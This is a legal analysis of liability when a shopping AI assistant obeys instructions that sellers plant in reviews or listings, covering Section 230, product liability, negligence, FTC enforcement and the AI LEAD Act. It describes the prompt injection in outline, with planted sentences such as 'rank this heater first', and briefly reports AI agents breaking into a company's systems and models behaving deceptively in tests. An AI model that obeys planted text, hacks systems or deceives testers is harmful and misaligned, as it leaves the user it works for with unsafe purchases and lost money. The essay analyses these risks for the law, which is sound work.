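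The case for keeping some immunity deserves more attention than it usually gets. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that Section 230 is valuable mainly because it ends weak lawsuits as early as possible. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation that the ruling will make early dismissal harder to get for small services as well as large ones. OpenAI can afford years of litigation, but a three-person start-up whose assistant compares camping stoves probably can't, even if it would eventually win every case.

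A careless repeal of Section 230 could also revive a problem that Congress passed the statute partly to fix. Courts had held online services that removed some offensive posts liable for the ones they missed, while services that removed nothing were safe. After such a repeal, a provider that filtered out most planted instructions might be accused of having taken control of the content, an accusation that a provider with no filter might avoid. A full repeal would also remove the statute's separate protection for services that restrict objectionable material in good faith, which a provider could try to use against a claim by an honest seller whose listing its filter wrongly blocked.

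These arguments are strongest for services that mostly carry other people's words, and they support a narrower rule better than complete immunity. In Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026), law professor Jess Miers says it is hard to justify holding companies liable when they have taken reasonable precautions and a user deliberately gets around them. Miers is talking about users who manipulate a chatbot, but the same principle applies to sellers who do. Under such a rule, a provider would have a defense if its model resisted nearly all planted instructions and one got through, but not if the model obeyed half of them. Although the rule would be called an immunity, a court applying it would have to ask much the same question as in an ordinary negligence case.

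## Is the provider liable for a defective product or for carelessness?

If Section 230 does not end the case, the user still needs a legal basis for making the provider pay. A product liability claim depends on whether the assistant was defective, and a negligence claim on whether the provider took reasonable care. Either claim could succeed for the burned user in outcome B, but a user who has only lost $48 normally can't recover under either. No American court appears to have decided a case about a manipulated shopping assistant, so the most similar cases are suits over chatbots, social media and goods sold on Amazon.

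### Is an assistant a product or a service?

Strict liability covers products but not services. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, an essay on California law, traces the distinction to mass production. A factory's customers could not inspect what they bought or find the careless step in a long production process, so judges stopped requiring them to prove carelessness. People who buy services usually deal directly with whoever performs them. The Restatement (Third) of Torts defines a product as tangible property but lets courts include other things, such as electricity, if people buy and use them in a similar way. An AI assistant is intangible, but the provider supplies the same software to millions of people it never meets.

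Judges have been reluctant to treat words and ideas as products. In *Winter*, the case about the mushroom encyclopedia, the Ninth Circuit rejected strict liability for that reason. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. It also suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be a product. A shopping assistant resembles the encyclopedia because it gives advice in words, and it resembles the chart because users rely on it as an instrument.

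In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let a mother whose son had killed himself bring product liability claims against the chatbot's company and Google. The claims could cover the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not the ideas in the boy's conversations with the chatbot. Conway accepted that the conversations may have done the harm, but wrote that they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects."

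The heater's buyer should therefore complain that the assistant cannot tell a stranger's text from the user's request, rather than that it gave bad advice. That inability is a fault in the software whatever the text says. But Conway was only deciding whether the case could proceed, and the settlement left her reasoning untested. Goldman suggested in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

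Other courts disagree about whether similar software is a product. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a California judge held that social media platforms are services and kept the product claims from the jury, which still found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026. In *Neville v. Snap*, a suit over minors who died after buying fentanyl from other Snapchat users, another California judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims continue. One federal judge, who has more than 2,200 social media cases, looks at what each feature does instead of classifying a whole platform, according to McGuireWoods' *Can Social Media or AI Be a Defective Product?* (2026).

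Suits against AI companies will probably produce the next rulings. A San Francisco court is coordinating twelve cases about psychological harm from ChatGPT, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

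OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is a product. It made that argument in response to three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Google argued in May that product liability does not suit a chatbot's changing outputs, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The case most like a bad recommendation may be that of a pastor who alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, as Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports. State and federal judges may disagree on the question, because in April Judge Seeborg refused to pause a federal suit against OpenAI while a similar state case continued, Courthouse News reported. The European Union has avoided this dispute by defining software as a product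 in legislation.

### Is weak resistance to manipulation a defect?

If the court treats the assistant as a product, the user must show that its design was defective. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs a design's benefits against its dangers. The Restatement (Third) requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible change that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The plaintiff must also show that the product was not reasonably safe without that change.

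For planted instructions, the user can point to one of the more resistant models that Louck and colleagues tested. Suppose the heater buyer's assistant follows half of the planted instructions it reads, causing an expected fire loss of 30 cents per purchase. A model that followed only 4% would cut the expected loss to 2.4 cents. The weaker design is hard to defend unless the better model costs at least 28 cents more per purchase, including the value of any lost usefulness.

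The provider would mainly argue that making the assistant safer could make it less useful. McGuireWoods points out that a "safer" algorithm may just be less effective, and Chen and colleagues found one model so cautious that it gave no useful answer to ten ordinary requests. This argument is weak for planted instructions, because no user wants an assistant that follows them. It is stronger for fake reviews, because an assistant that discounts everything sellers and reviewers write is not much help with shopping.

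California's version of the test is easier on plaintiffs. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff there only has to show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This would help the heater's buyer considerably, because the buyer doesn't have the provider's test results.

Some states also use the consumer-expectation test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect in normal use. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, relies on this test in its suit against OpenAI, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). An ordinary user surely expects a shopping assistant not to follow instructions from strangers, but might not expect it to detect 50 fake reviews, because people often fall for fake reviews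 themselves.

California courts reserve the consumer-expectation test for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. The judge in *K.G.M.* refused to apply either of the state's design-defect tests to social media because everyone uses it differently. SCOCAblog argues that this reasoning confuses what users see with the underlying design, which is the same for everyone. That argument is more convincing for a shopping assistant, since people who ask for a heater all want roughly the same thing.

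The provider could also object that the heater caused the fire and that the assistant cannot directly injure anyone. Strict liability applies to products that are unreasonably dangerous, and a judge might consider an easily manipulated shopping assistant poor quality but not unreasonably dangerous. The aeronautical charts are a good answer, because a wrong chart also does no harm until a pilot relies on it.

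### Would a warning have been enough?

A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning about a foreseeable risk. Assistants commonly display a notice that they can make mistakes, but few users would infer from this that a seller can plant text to change the recommendation. A court could well find the notice inadequate.

It is harder to prove that a better warning would have prevented the fire. Conway noted in *Garcia* that in Florida a plaintiff who did not read a warning, or who already knew the risk, cannot win on this theory. She let the claim continue because the mother said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger. The heater's buyer would have to say something similar, such as that they would have looked up the safety certificate themselves. A sentence in the terms of service would hardly have prompted that, but a message on the approval screen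 saying the assistant had found no certificate for this heater might have stopped the purchase.

A warning does not excuse a dangerous design when a reasonable safer one was available. McGuireWoods adds that because software companies continually update their products, courts may require them to keep warning users and adding safeguards as evidence of harm accumulates. Under such a duty, a provider that learned in February that planted reviews steer its assistant could not defend itself by showing what it knew at launch if a product the assistant recommended caused a fire in November.

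### Does the provider owe users care in recommending products?

A negligence claim doesn't require the court to decide whether the assistant is a product, and the plaintiffs in *K.G.M.* won on negligence. The user must first show that the provider owed them a duty of care. Courts usually find one when the defendant's conduct creates a risk of physical injury. In *Garcia*, Conway applied a Florida rule that a duty arises when someone creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it. She held that releasing the app met that standard if the mother's allegations were true. By the same reasoning, a provider whose assistant buys heaters owes some duty of care to the people who will use them.

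When the assistant only recommends a heater, older cases about magazines are relevant. In *Yuhas v. Mudge* (1974), a New Jersey court held that Popular Mechanics owed no duty to people hurt by fireworks from one of its advertisers. But in *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a woman who slipped in new shoes sue Good Housekeeping's publisher because the shoes carried the magazine's seal and the magazine had told readers it made sure such products were good. She could sue over a careless endorsement, but not under strict liability. An assistant that compares ten heaters and names one as the best is much more like a magazine endorsing a product than one running an advertisement.

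The user must also show that the provider breached its duty. A provider might reply that its assistant was no easier to manipulate than most others. Learned Hand rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Comparisons with other assistants therefore help users more than providers, since a provider looks careless if rival assistants resist planted instructions that its own obeys, and may still be liable if they all obey.

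A sensible-person standard would be harsher on the provider for planted instructions and more lenient for fake reviews. The most reasonable standard is what a provider could have achieved at an acceptable cost, which is again Hand's test.

A provider that did not train the model can still be careless. It might choose a model that did badly in published tests, or let the assistant buy electrical goods without any check on the seller. Since January 2026, California law has also barred companies from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

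### Can the provider blame the manipulator?

The provider may argue that the manipulator's deliberate wrong broke the chain of causation. In *Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983), two teenagers who worked at a high school took chemicals from a poorly secured storeroom and left them in bushes, where an eight-year-old boy found them and burned himself. New York's highest court upheld liability because the risk of theft was a reason to secure the chemicals. Likewise, the risk of planted text is the reason to make an assistant resistant to it, so the provider's argument should fail in the main version of the heater case.

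In the Florida State University cases, OpenAI says it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information. It has a better argument there because the user was the criminal, whereas the heater's buyer is the victim and the assistant itself did what the manipulator wanted.

The harm must also result from the risk that made the provider's conduct careless. In *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough* (1899), a tree fell on a speeding streetcar. The car was under the tree because of its speed, but speeding did not make the tree more likely to fall, so the court did not hold it against the driver. Suppose planted text makes the assistant choose a fully certified heater that catches fire because of one faulty wire. The manipulation led to the purchase, but it did not make a fire more likely than if the assistant had chosen honestly. The untested heater is different, because untested heaters are more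 likely to catch fire.

### Why $30,000 is easier to recover than $48

A claim for Outcome A usually fails against the provider, even if the user can prove carelessness, because the $48 is pure economic loss. Courts give two reasons for barring tort claims over such losses. The first is that financial losses can spread almost without limit, while physical accidents injure a limited number of people. The second is that people who deal with each other can decide by contract who bears the cost of a bad bargain. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the Supreme Court rejected tort claims over ship turbines that had damaged only themselves, which left the ships' operators with only their contract remedies. The heater's buyer has a contract with the provider, but the provider promises almost nothing in it.

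The rule does not block the claims for the burn and the house in outcome B. The ruined heater might also count as other property in a suit against the provider, because the allegedly defective product in that suit is the assistant, but this would add only $48 to the claim.

The economic loss rule also varies by state. In *Tiara Condominium v. Marsh & McLennan* (2013), Florida's Supreme Court confined it to product liability. A Floridian who has lost $48 might therefore do better by calling the assistant a service, while the burned user should argue that it is a product.

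A claim for negligent misrepresentation can sometimes avoid the rule. A business that carelessly supplies false information to guide someone's transaction may have to pay for the resulting financial loss if the person was justified in relying on that information. The claim requires a false statement of fact, such as the assistant writing that the heater "passed a safety test" when it had not. "Best heater under $60" is mostly opinion, and an assistant that only placed the order made no statement about the heater.

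States limit these claims further. New York requires a special relationship between the parties, such as one in which one party relies on the other's unusual expertise. The Restatement's version covers information for use in "business transactions," which may not include buying a heater for one's bedroom. The provider could also argue that nobody should have relied on the statement, because it gave users notice that the assistant makes mistakes.

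### Is the provider a seller of the heater?

The user could also try to hold the provider liable for the defective heater instead of the defective assistant. Every business in a defective product's chain of sale, including the shop, is normally strictly liable for injuries the product causes. American courts have disagreed for years about whether Amazon belongs in that chain when an independent seller uses its marketplace.

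In *Oberdorf v. Amazon* (2019), a dog collar broke and the leash snapped back, blinding Heather Oberdorf in one eye. Nobody could find the collar's seller. A Third Circuit panel held that Amazon was a seller under Pennsylvania law, partly because it was the only business she could reach and it could remove dangerous goods. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which canceled the panel's decision, and the parties settled before Pennsylvania's Supreme Court could decide whether Amazon was a seller.

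*Bolger v. Amazon* (2020) has had more influence. Angela Bolger suffered severe burns when a replacement laptop battery exploded. The listing named the seller as "E-Life," which JD Supra describes as a fictitious name for a Hong Kong company. The seller used Fulfilled by Amazon, a program in which Amazon stores the goods, takes payment, ships orders and answers customers' questions. The California Court of Appeal held that Amazon could be strictly liable. Another panel followed *Bolger* in *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), a hoverboard case. The *Loomis* opinion, which appears in Dolan Law Firm's *Amazon Product Liability Case California* (2024), repeats *Bolger*'s description of Amazon as an "integral part of the overall producing and marketing enterprise." According to the law firm Horvitz & Levy, Justice Wiley emphasized in a concurrence that modern tort law tries to minimize the social cost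 of accidents and that Amazon is well placed to help.

Most courts have restricted liability to the manufacturer and the independent seller, according to WSGR's *Are Online Marketplaces Liable for Product Defects?* (2021). The Texas Supreme Court did so in 2021 because Amazon had never owned the product.

The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission has used a different law against Amazon. In July 2024, its commissioners unanimously decided that Amazon was a "distributor" of more than 400,000 dangerous products from independent sellers, including faulty carbon monoxide detectors and hairdryers without protection against electrocution. This made Amazon responsible for recalling them. The commission wrote that Amazon could not avoid its duties "simply because some portion of its extensive services involves logistics," as New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported.

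Amazon sued the commission in March 2025, according to Foley's *The CPSC and Amazon*. Amazon argues that it is only an intermediary, like a delivery service, as Consumer Reports' *Amazon refuses to take legal responsibility for consumer safety* explains. The commission's order concerns recalls, so it would not compensate anyone for a fire even if Amazon loses.

An AI provider usually plays a smaller part in a sale than Amazon did in the sale of Bolger's battery. With ChatGPT Wallet, the seller controls the price, delivery and customer service, so OpenAI would probably not count as a seller even in California. But the assistant chooses the product, whereas Bolger chose her own battery. If courts read *Bolger* as placing liability on whoever can best prevent accidents, the assistant's role in choosing the product could matter more than the provider's lack of a warehouse.

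Amazon's own assistant is an easier case. Suppose Alexa for Shopping buys the heater for a Californian from an independent seller that uses Fulfilled by Amazon. The burned user could sue Amazon over the heater itself without having to prove that anyone had manipulated the assistant.

### Dividing the $30,000

A developer that supplies the model to another company can be liable as the maker of a component, but usually only if the component was itself defective or the developer took a substantial part in building it into the finished product. Conway declined to dismiss Google from *Garcia* partly because of its alleged "considerable level of involvement" in the chatbot, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Google responded that it had not created, designed or managed the app. The heater's buyer might not need to show such involvement, because a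 model that follows planted text is arguably a defective component.

When several parties are at fault, the jury assigns each a percentage of the blame. Suppose a marketing firm planted the reviews, the seller asked no questions about the firm's methods, and the user left the heater running next to a curtain. A jury might assign 40% of the $30,000 in damage to the marketing firm, 25% to the seller, 15% to the provider, 10% to the developer and 10% to the user. Most states would then reduce the user's award by the user's $3,000 share, to $27,000. A few, including Maryland and Virginia, still bar a careless plaintiff from recovering anything on a negligence claim.

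The marketing firm and the seller owe $19,500 of the award but may have disappeared or run out of money. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the user loses whatever those two fail to pay. Under joint and several liability, the user can collect the whole $27,000 from any one defendant. That defendant can then demand that the others reimburse it for their shares, which is called contribution.

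States differ on who covers a defendant's share of the damages when it can't be collected. Some divide it among the remaining defendants, and others also assign part of it to a careless plaintiff. Under a Restatement rule that fits the heater case especially well, a defendant who carelessly failed to protect someone from a deliberate wrong is liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as its own.

| Rule, if the marketing firm and seller pay nothing | Provider pays | Developer pays | User bears |
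|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $4,500 | $3,000 | $22,500 |
| Missing shares divided between provider and developer | $16,200 | $10,800 | $3,000 |
| Missing shares divided among provider, developer and user | $12,857 | $8,571 | $8,572 |
| Only the marketing firm's share moves to provider and developer | $11,700 | $7,800 | $10,500 |

Florida generally uses several liability for negligence. California uses joint and several liability for financial losses, such as repairs and medical bills, but not for pain. The same fire could therefore cost the provider $4,500 in Florida and $16,200 in California, or more if the developer also cannot pay.

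Indemnity shifts an entire loss from one party to another. A shop that did nothing wrong can often recover from the manufacturer everything it paid out over a defective product, and companies can also agree on indemnity by contract. The agreement between the provider and the developer may therefore affect who bears the loss more than the percentages of fault the jury assigns. A start-up that builds a shopping tool on a large developer's model will rarely have enough bargaining power to make the developer cover its losses.

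### The AI LEAD Act and similar bills

The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let individuals, groups of users and attorneys general sue over them in federal court. Developers would be liable for carelessness in design or warnings and for breaking express promises, and strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects. A plaintiff who claims careless design would have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable."

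The bill would greatly help users in outcome A. Its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury," so the economic loss rule would probably no longer block a claim for $48. The bill would also void terms of service that waive users' rights, rule out a forum or unreasonably limit liability. That would threaten the liability caps and class-action bans in many providers' terms, so 10,000 buyers might be able to sue together.

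The bill is more lenient toward a "deployer," a category that includes companies offering someone else's model to the public. A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It could also be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then seek indemnity from that developer. A start-up might therefore choose a model that follows half of all planted instructions and leave the developer to pay. Allowing this seems a mistake, because the choice of model is one of a provider's best defenses. But the start-up might still be liable as a developer, because the bill defines AI systems broadly enough to cover the finished shopping tool, which the start-up developed.

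The bill's clause on shared fault makes each company "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that its own conduct caused. Joint and several liability normally means being liable for other parties' portions too, so a court could read the clause as limiting each company to its own portion or as making it liable for the others' as well. The bill also does not specify how to count the fault of an outsider who planted the text.

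PolicyRisk's legislation-tracking page *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as introduced, so it too will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict. States have been much more active than Congress, and Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* counts about 100 AI measures that 38 states enacted in 2025.

Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act has a similar aim. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would instead protect developers from some lawsuits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided that the developers publish documentation about how the systems work. It would not cover an assistant that shops for consumers.

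## When does the FTC hold a go-between responsible for others' deception?

The economic loss rule defeats most tort claims for the $48, but it does not restrict the FTC. The agency can act against a business that cost 10,000 buyers $48 each even if the heaters injured nobody. It has often pursued intermediaries that passed along another company's deception, and in most of those cases the intermediary knew about the deception or had good reason to know. A provider that has never heard of the heater's reviews is therefore fairly safe, but it loses that safety if it ignores a specific warning.

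### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 has separate tests for deception and unfairness. A practice is deceptive if it involves a representation or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and that is material, meaning it affects their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that anyone intended to deceive. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh.

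The deception test, read literally, could cover an assistant's honest mistakes. If the assistant writes that the untested heater "passed a safety test," the statement is false, material and likely to mislead, whatever the provider intended. The FTC does not seem to want to apply the test that broadly. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) notes that, in a policy statement proposed in July, the agency accepts that wrong answers do not necessarily violate Section 5. The agency would more likely argue that the provider shares responsibility for the seller's deception or that offering such an easily manipulated assistant is unfair.

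### LeadClick and the fake news sites

The leading case on shared responsibility for deception is the Second Circuit's *FTC v. LeadClick Media, LLC* (2016). LeanSpa sold supposed weight-loss and colon-cleanse products online through "free" trials that turned into recurring charges. In September 2010 it hired LeadClick, an affiliate network that recruited independent website owners, called affiliates, to advertise LeanSpa's products. LeanSpa paid LeadClick $35 to $45 for each customer who signed up for a trial, and LeadClick passed 80% to 90% of that to the affiliate who had referred the customer.

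Many affiliates built sites that looked like news outlets. The sites showed comments from invented customers and photos of invented reporters who had supposedly tested the products. LeadClick did not create these sites, but it depended on them. An FTC investigator identified 24 affiliate sites that had each sent at least 1,000 people to LeanSpa through the network, and all 24 were fake news sites.

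LeadClick's employees knew that affiliates were using fake news sites, and they helped. One told an affiliate that "News Style landers are totally fine." (A lander is the page an ad leads to.) When another affiliate considered removing the reporter photos from his site, an employee advised him to keep them and "just add advertorial." An employee also told an affiliate that claiming a loss of 10 to 12 pounds in four weeks would sound more realistic than anything higher. LeadClick also bought advertising space on real news sites to resell to affiliates with fake ones.

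The Second Circuit held that a company violates Section 5 if it knows about a deception and either participates directly in it or has the authority to control it but lets it continue. The court rejected LeadClick's argument that only the people who made the false statements could be liable for them. LeadClick participated directly because its employees suggested edits to the sites, and it had the authority to control the deception because its standard contract required affiliates to submit their pages for approval.

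LeadClick also argued that this was liability for aiding and abetting, which the FTC Act does not mention. The court held that a company that knowingly allows deception under its control commits a deceptive practice itself, and it did not decide whether aiding someone else's deception is enough. Goldman, in *Does the FTC Get a Free Pass From Section 230?*, calls this "a bizarre and overly expansive way" to define direct liability. His criticism is reasonable for companies that merely fail to stop deception, but LeadClick's employees had done far more than that.

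Section 230 did not help LeadClick either. The court doubted that LeadClick was an interactive computer service, because customers passed through its tracking server without noticing and got nothing from it. The court did not have to decide that question, because LeadClick did not meet the other two requirements for immunity. It had helped develop the deceptive content, and the FTC was suing over its own conduct rather than over the publication of someone else's words. According to *2nd Circuit Denies Section 230 Immunity for Acts of Affiliate Marketers* (Doran and Rosenfeld, 2016), the Second Circuit was only the third federal appeals court to deny the immunity. Goldman objects that the court used the same evidence to establish liability and to reject the defense.

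The provider of the assistant that recommended the heater is in a much better position than LeadClick. It did not recruit the seller, suggest edits to the reviews or pay anyone for sending it customers. It also cannot delete reviews from someone else's marketplace. But it controls what its assistant recommends, so a court applying the LeadClick rule would have to decide whether the deceptive content is the review or the recommendation.

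### When carrying out a fraud is unfair

*FTC v. Neovi* (2010) extends liability further because it rests on unfairness. Neovi ran Qchex, a website that created and delivered checks for its customers. Fraudsters used it to draw checks on other people's bank accounts. The Ninth Circuit rejected Neovi's argument that the fraudsters, not the company, had created the bad checks. It held Neovi liable because the company had produced and delivered the checks without properly verifying them, while having reason to believe that a vast number were unauthorized. The court added that Section 5 does not require actual knowledge of the harm if it is a predictable consequence of the company's actions.

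An assistant that places an order resembles Qchex because the company's software performs the step that takes the victim's money. Neovi created checks from stolen account numbers, much as the assistant makes a purchase based on a sentence in a review. But Neovi's fraudsters were its own customers, and their victims had no chance to stop the checks. The heater's buyer approved the purchase, so the provider would argue that the buyer could have avoided the loss. That argument is weak when the approval screen gives no hint that anything is wrong.

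The FTC has also brought unfairness claims against companies that were themselves victims. Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and took customers' card details, and the FTC sued Wyndham over its weak security. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals attack the business. The Third Circuit rejected the argument and let the case continue. A provider whose assistant followed planted instructions would probably make the same argument and should expect a court to reject it.

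Payment processors are a more recent target. In June 2025 the processor Paddle agreed to pay $5 million to settle allegations that it engaged in unfair payment practices and facilitated deceptive tech-support schemes. In January 2026 the FTC asked a court to hold other processors in contempt for violating a 2015 order. Mufarrige (2026), the director of the agency's consumer protection bureau, described this work in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* as action against firms that help dishonest merchants use the payment system.

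Payment processors have less excuse for ignorance than most AI providers. A processor signs up each merchant, and every chargeback is slight evidence of a problem with that merchant. The heater's buyers would complain to the seller, the marketplace or their banks, and the AI provider might never see those complaints.

### The Rytr case

The FTC has a third theory, means and instrumentalities, which makes a business liable for supplying others with the tools they use to deceive. The agency's most important statement on how this theory applies to AI concerns a small company called Rytr.

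Rytr sells a generative AI writing service that had a feature for writing customer reviews. In September 2024, the FTC alleged in a complaint that the feature gave users the means to deceive consumers. It also alleged that offering the feature was unfair because the feature could produce many reviews without regard for accuracy. According to the complaint, some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, and the feature had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled, and on December 16, 2024, a majority of commissioners approved a final order banning it from offering any service for generating reviews.

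Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. Ferguson wrote that under the majority's theory, the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones would be equally liable, because someone will use each of them for a false advertisement. He warned of "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle."

Ferguson later became chairman. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan directed the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On December 22, 2025, the FTC voted 2–0 to set aside the Rytr order, with Rytr's consent.

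The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* recognizes at least three situations in which means and instrumentalities may apply:

- A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on their customers.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier "knows, or has reason to know" that the person receiving the product will use it to violate Section 5.

The commissioners found none of these in the complaint. Rytr had not written anyone's marketing material, and its tool had an honest use, since a real customer could ask for a first draft and edit it. The large numbers of reviews were not enough to establish knowledge. The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew or should have known that users were deceiving anyone with the reviews, or even that anyone had published them. The unfairness claim also failed because the complaint identified no likely injury and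 left out the tool's benefits.

The order thus requires that the supplier know, or have "reason to know", that a particular recipient will misuse what it supplies. The mere possibility of misuse is not enough, nor is suspicious usage. Mufarrige gives the example of *Waltham Watch v. FTC* (1963), in which a trademark owner had learned from complaints that its licensees were using the name to mislead people about who made their watches.

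The order does not bind courts, and a future commission could abandon it as easily as this one abandoned the 2024 order. Its reasoning on unfairness also depended on the lack of any identified victim, whereas a complaint about the heater could describe 10,000 victims.

Another reason the means and instrumentalities theory fits the heater case badly is that it concerns supplying a tool to someone who uses it to deceive. The provider supplies its assistant to the user, who deceives nobody, and the seller manipulates the assistant from outside. The theory would more naturally cover a firm that sells software for writing planted reviews, or a marketplace that keeps hosting a seller after learning what the seller's reviews contain, although Section 230 might protect the marketplace.

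### The CMG complaints

In May 2026, five months after the Rytr decision, the FTC used the theory again in complaints against CMG Media and two smaller marketing firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works. The three firms had allegedly told small businesses that an AI tool called "Active Listening" could pick up conversations from people's smart devices and use them to target advertisements. According to the FTC, the firms had no such tool and were buying email lists from data brokers and reselling them at a large markup.

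All three firms faced a deception claim. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) explains that the FTC added the means-and-instrumentalities claim only against the two smaller firms, because they had supplied CMG with the misleading marketing material. This is the first situation on the Rytr list. The material was already false when the two firms handed it over. An AI assistant is more like Rytr's tool, which could produce true or false reviews depending on what the user wanted.

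The CMG case suggests that the FTC could more easily reach an AI provider by challenging what the provider says about its own product. DLA Piper counted 13 cases since 2024 in which the agency accused companies of making deceptive claims about AI. If a provider advertises that its assistant cannot be manipulated, and the assistant follows half of the planted instructions it reads, the advertisement is deceptive. The FTC could challenge it without connecting the provider to any seller.

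### Ferguson's remarks and the 2026 investigation

Ferguson still opposes a broad role for the agency. He told Congress in April 2026 that the FTC should not become an overarching AI regulator, as Koenig (2026) reported in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*. He took a tougher tone toward AI companies after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. At a Reuters event on September 25, he criticized people who talk about AI agents as if they were human, because he thinks this helps companies escape liability for what they caused. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan considers these remarks the clearest statement on the subject from any administration official.

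The remark is consistent with Ferguson's dissent in Rytr, since in both he blames the person who directs the tool. It is less helpful in the heater case, where the user told the assistant to find a good heater, the seller used text to instruct it to order a bad one, and the provider gave neither instruction. Under Ferguson's principle, the FTC would therefore blame the seller first. It would need another reason to hold the provider responsible, such as the provider's decision to release a tool that strangers could easily direct.

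Five days after the event, Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) quoted a senior FTC official describing an industry-wide investigation into the dangers AI poses to consumers. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that it also covered METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The investigation had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

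On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena. The demands, each more than 50 pages long, cover documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The agency also plans to make top executives testify. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). No complaint against either company appears to have followed by early December.

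The investigation is about AI models that hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, not about shopping. But its requests for marketing materials and records of safeguards would let the FTC compare what the companies tell customers with what they know. Any internal tests of prompt injection that the companies hand over would be good evidence of what a provider had reason to know.

### Ignorance, warning and avoidance

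Suppose first that the provider knows nothing about the heater's reviews, only what everyone in the industry knows, that sellers sometimes plant text. That is not enough under the LeadClick rule, because LeadClick knew that its own affiliates were running fake news sites, not just that such sites were common. It is not enough under the Rytr order either. The provider's main risk is unfairness, since under *Neovi* the harm need only be predictable. The outcome would then depend on whether the service's benefits outweigh the injury. A provider whose model resists planted instructions can argue that its service is useful and fails only occasionally. If a provider's model instead obeys half of all planted instructions and a better one costs about the same, there is little benefit to weigh against the injury.

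The FTC's case is stronger if the provider has received a specific warning. If a rival heater maker sent the provider a link to the listing and a copy of the planted text after 4,000 sales, the provider would know about the deception and could within minutes stop its assistant from recommending the heater. If it did nothing while the assistant ordered 6,000 more, the FTC would have a good argument under the LeadClick rule for those later sales, which would cost buyers $288,000. The provider would answer that Section 230, as interpreted in *Zeran*, protects it from liability for failing to act on a complaint. Section 230 applies to the FTC's civil cases too, so the outcome would depend on whether the assistant's recommendation is the provider's own content.

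A general warning has less effect because it gives a provider no particular listing to remove. When Zhang and colleagues told xAI about their altered product photos, for example, they described a weakness in its models, not a dishonest seller. Such a report would still strengthen an unfairness claim because it makes later injuries more predictable.

The hardest case is a provider that avoids looking for manipulation. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A provider that switches off a scanner because it keeps finding planted reviews would fit that description. A provider that never built a scanner probably would not, which gives providers a reason not to build one. "Reason to know" is a broader standard than deliberate blindness, and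 a provider whose records are full of sentences such as "rank this heater first" arguably meets it. But the commissioners who set the Rytr order aside were not persuaded by records of thousands of reviews, so they would probably want evidence that someone at the provider had noticed the planted text.

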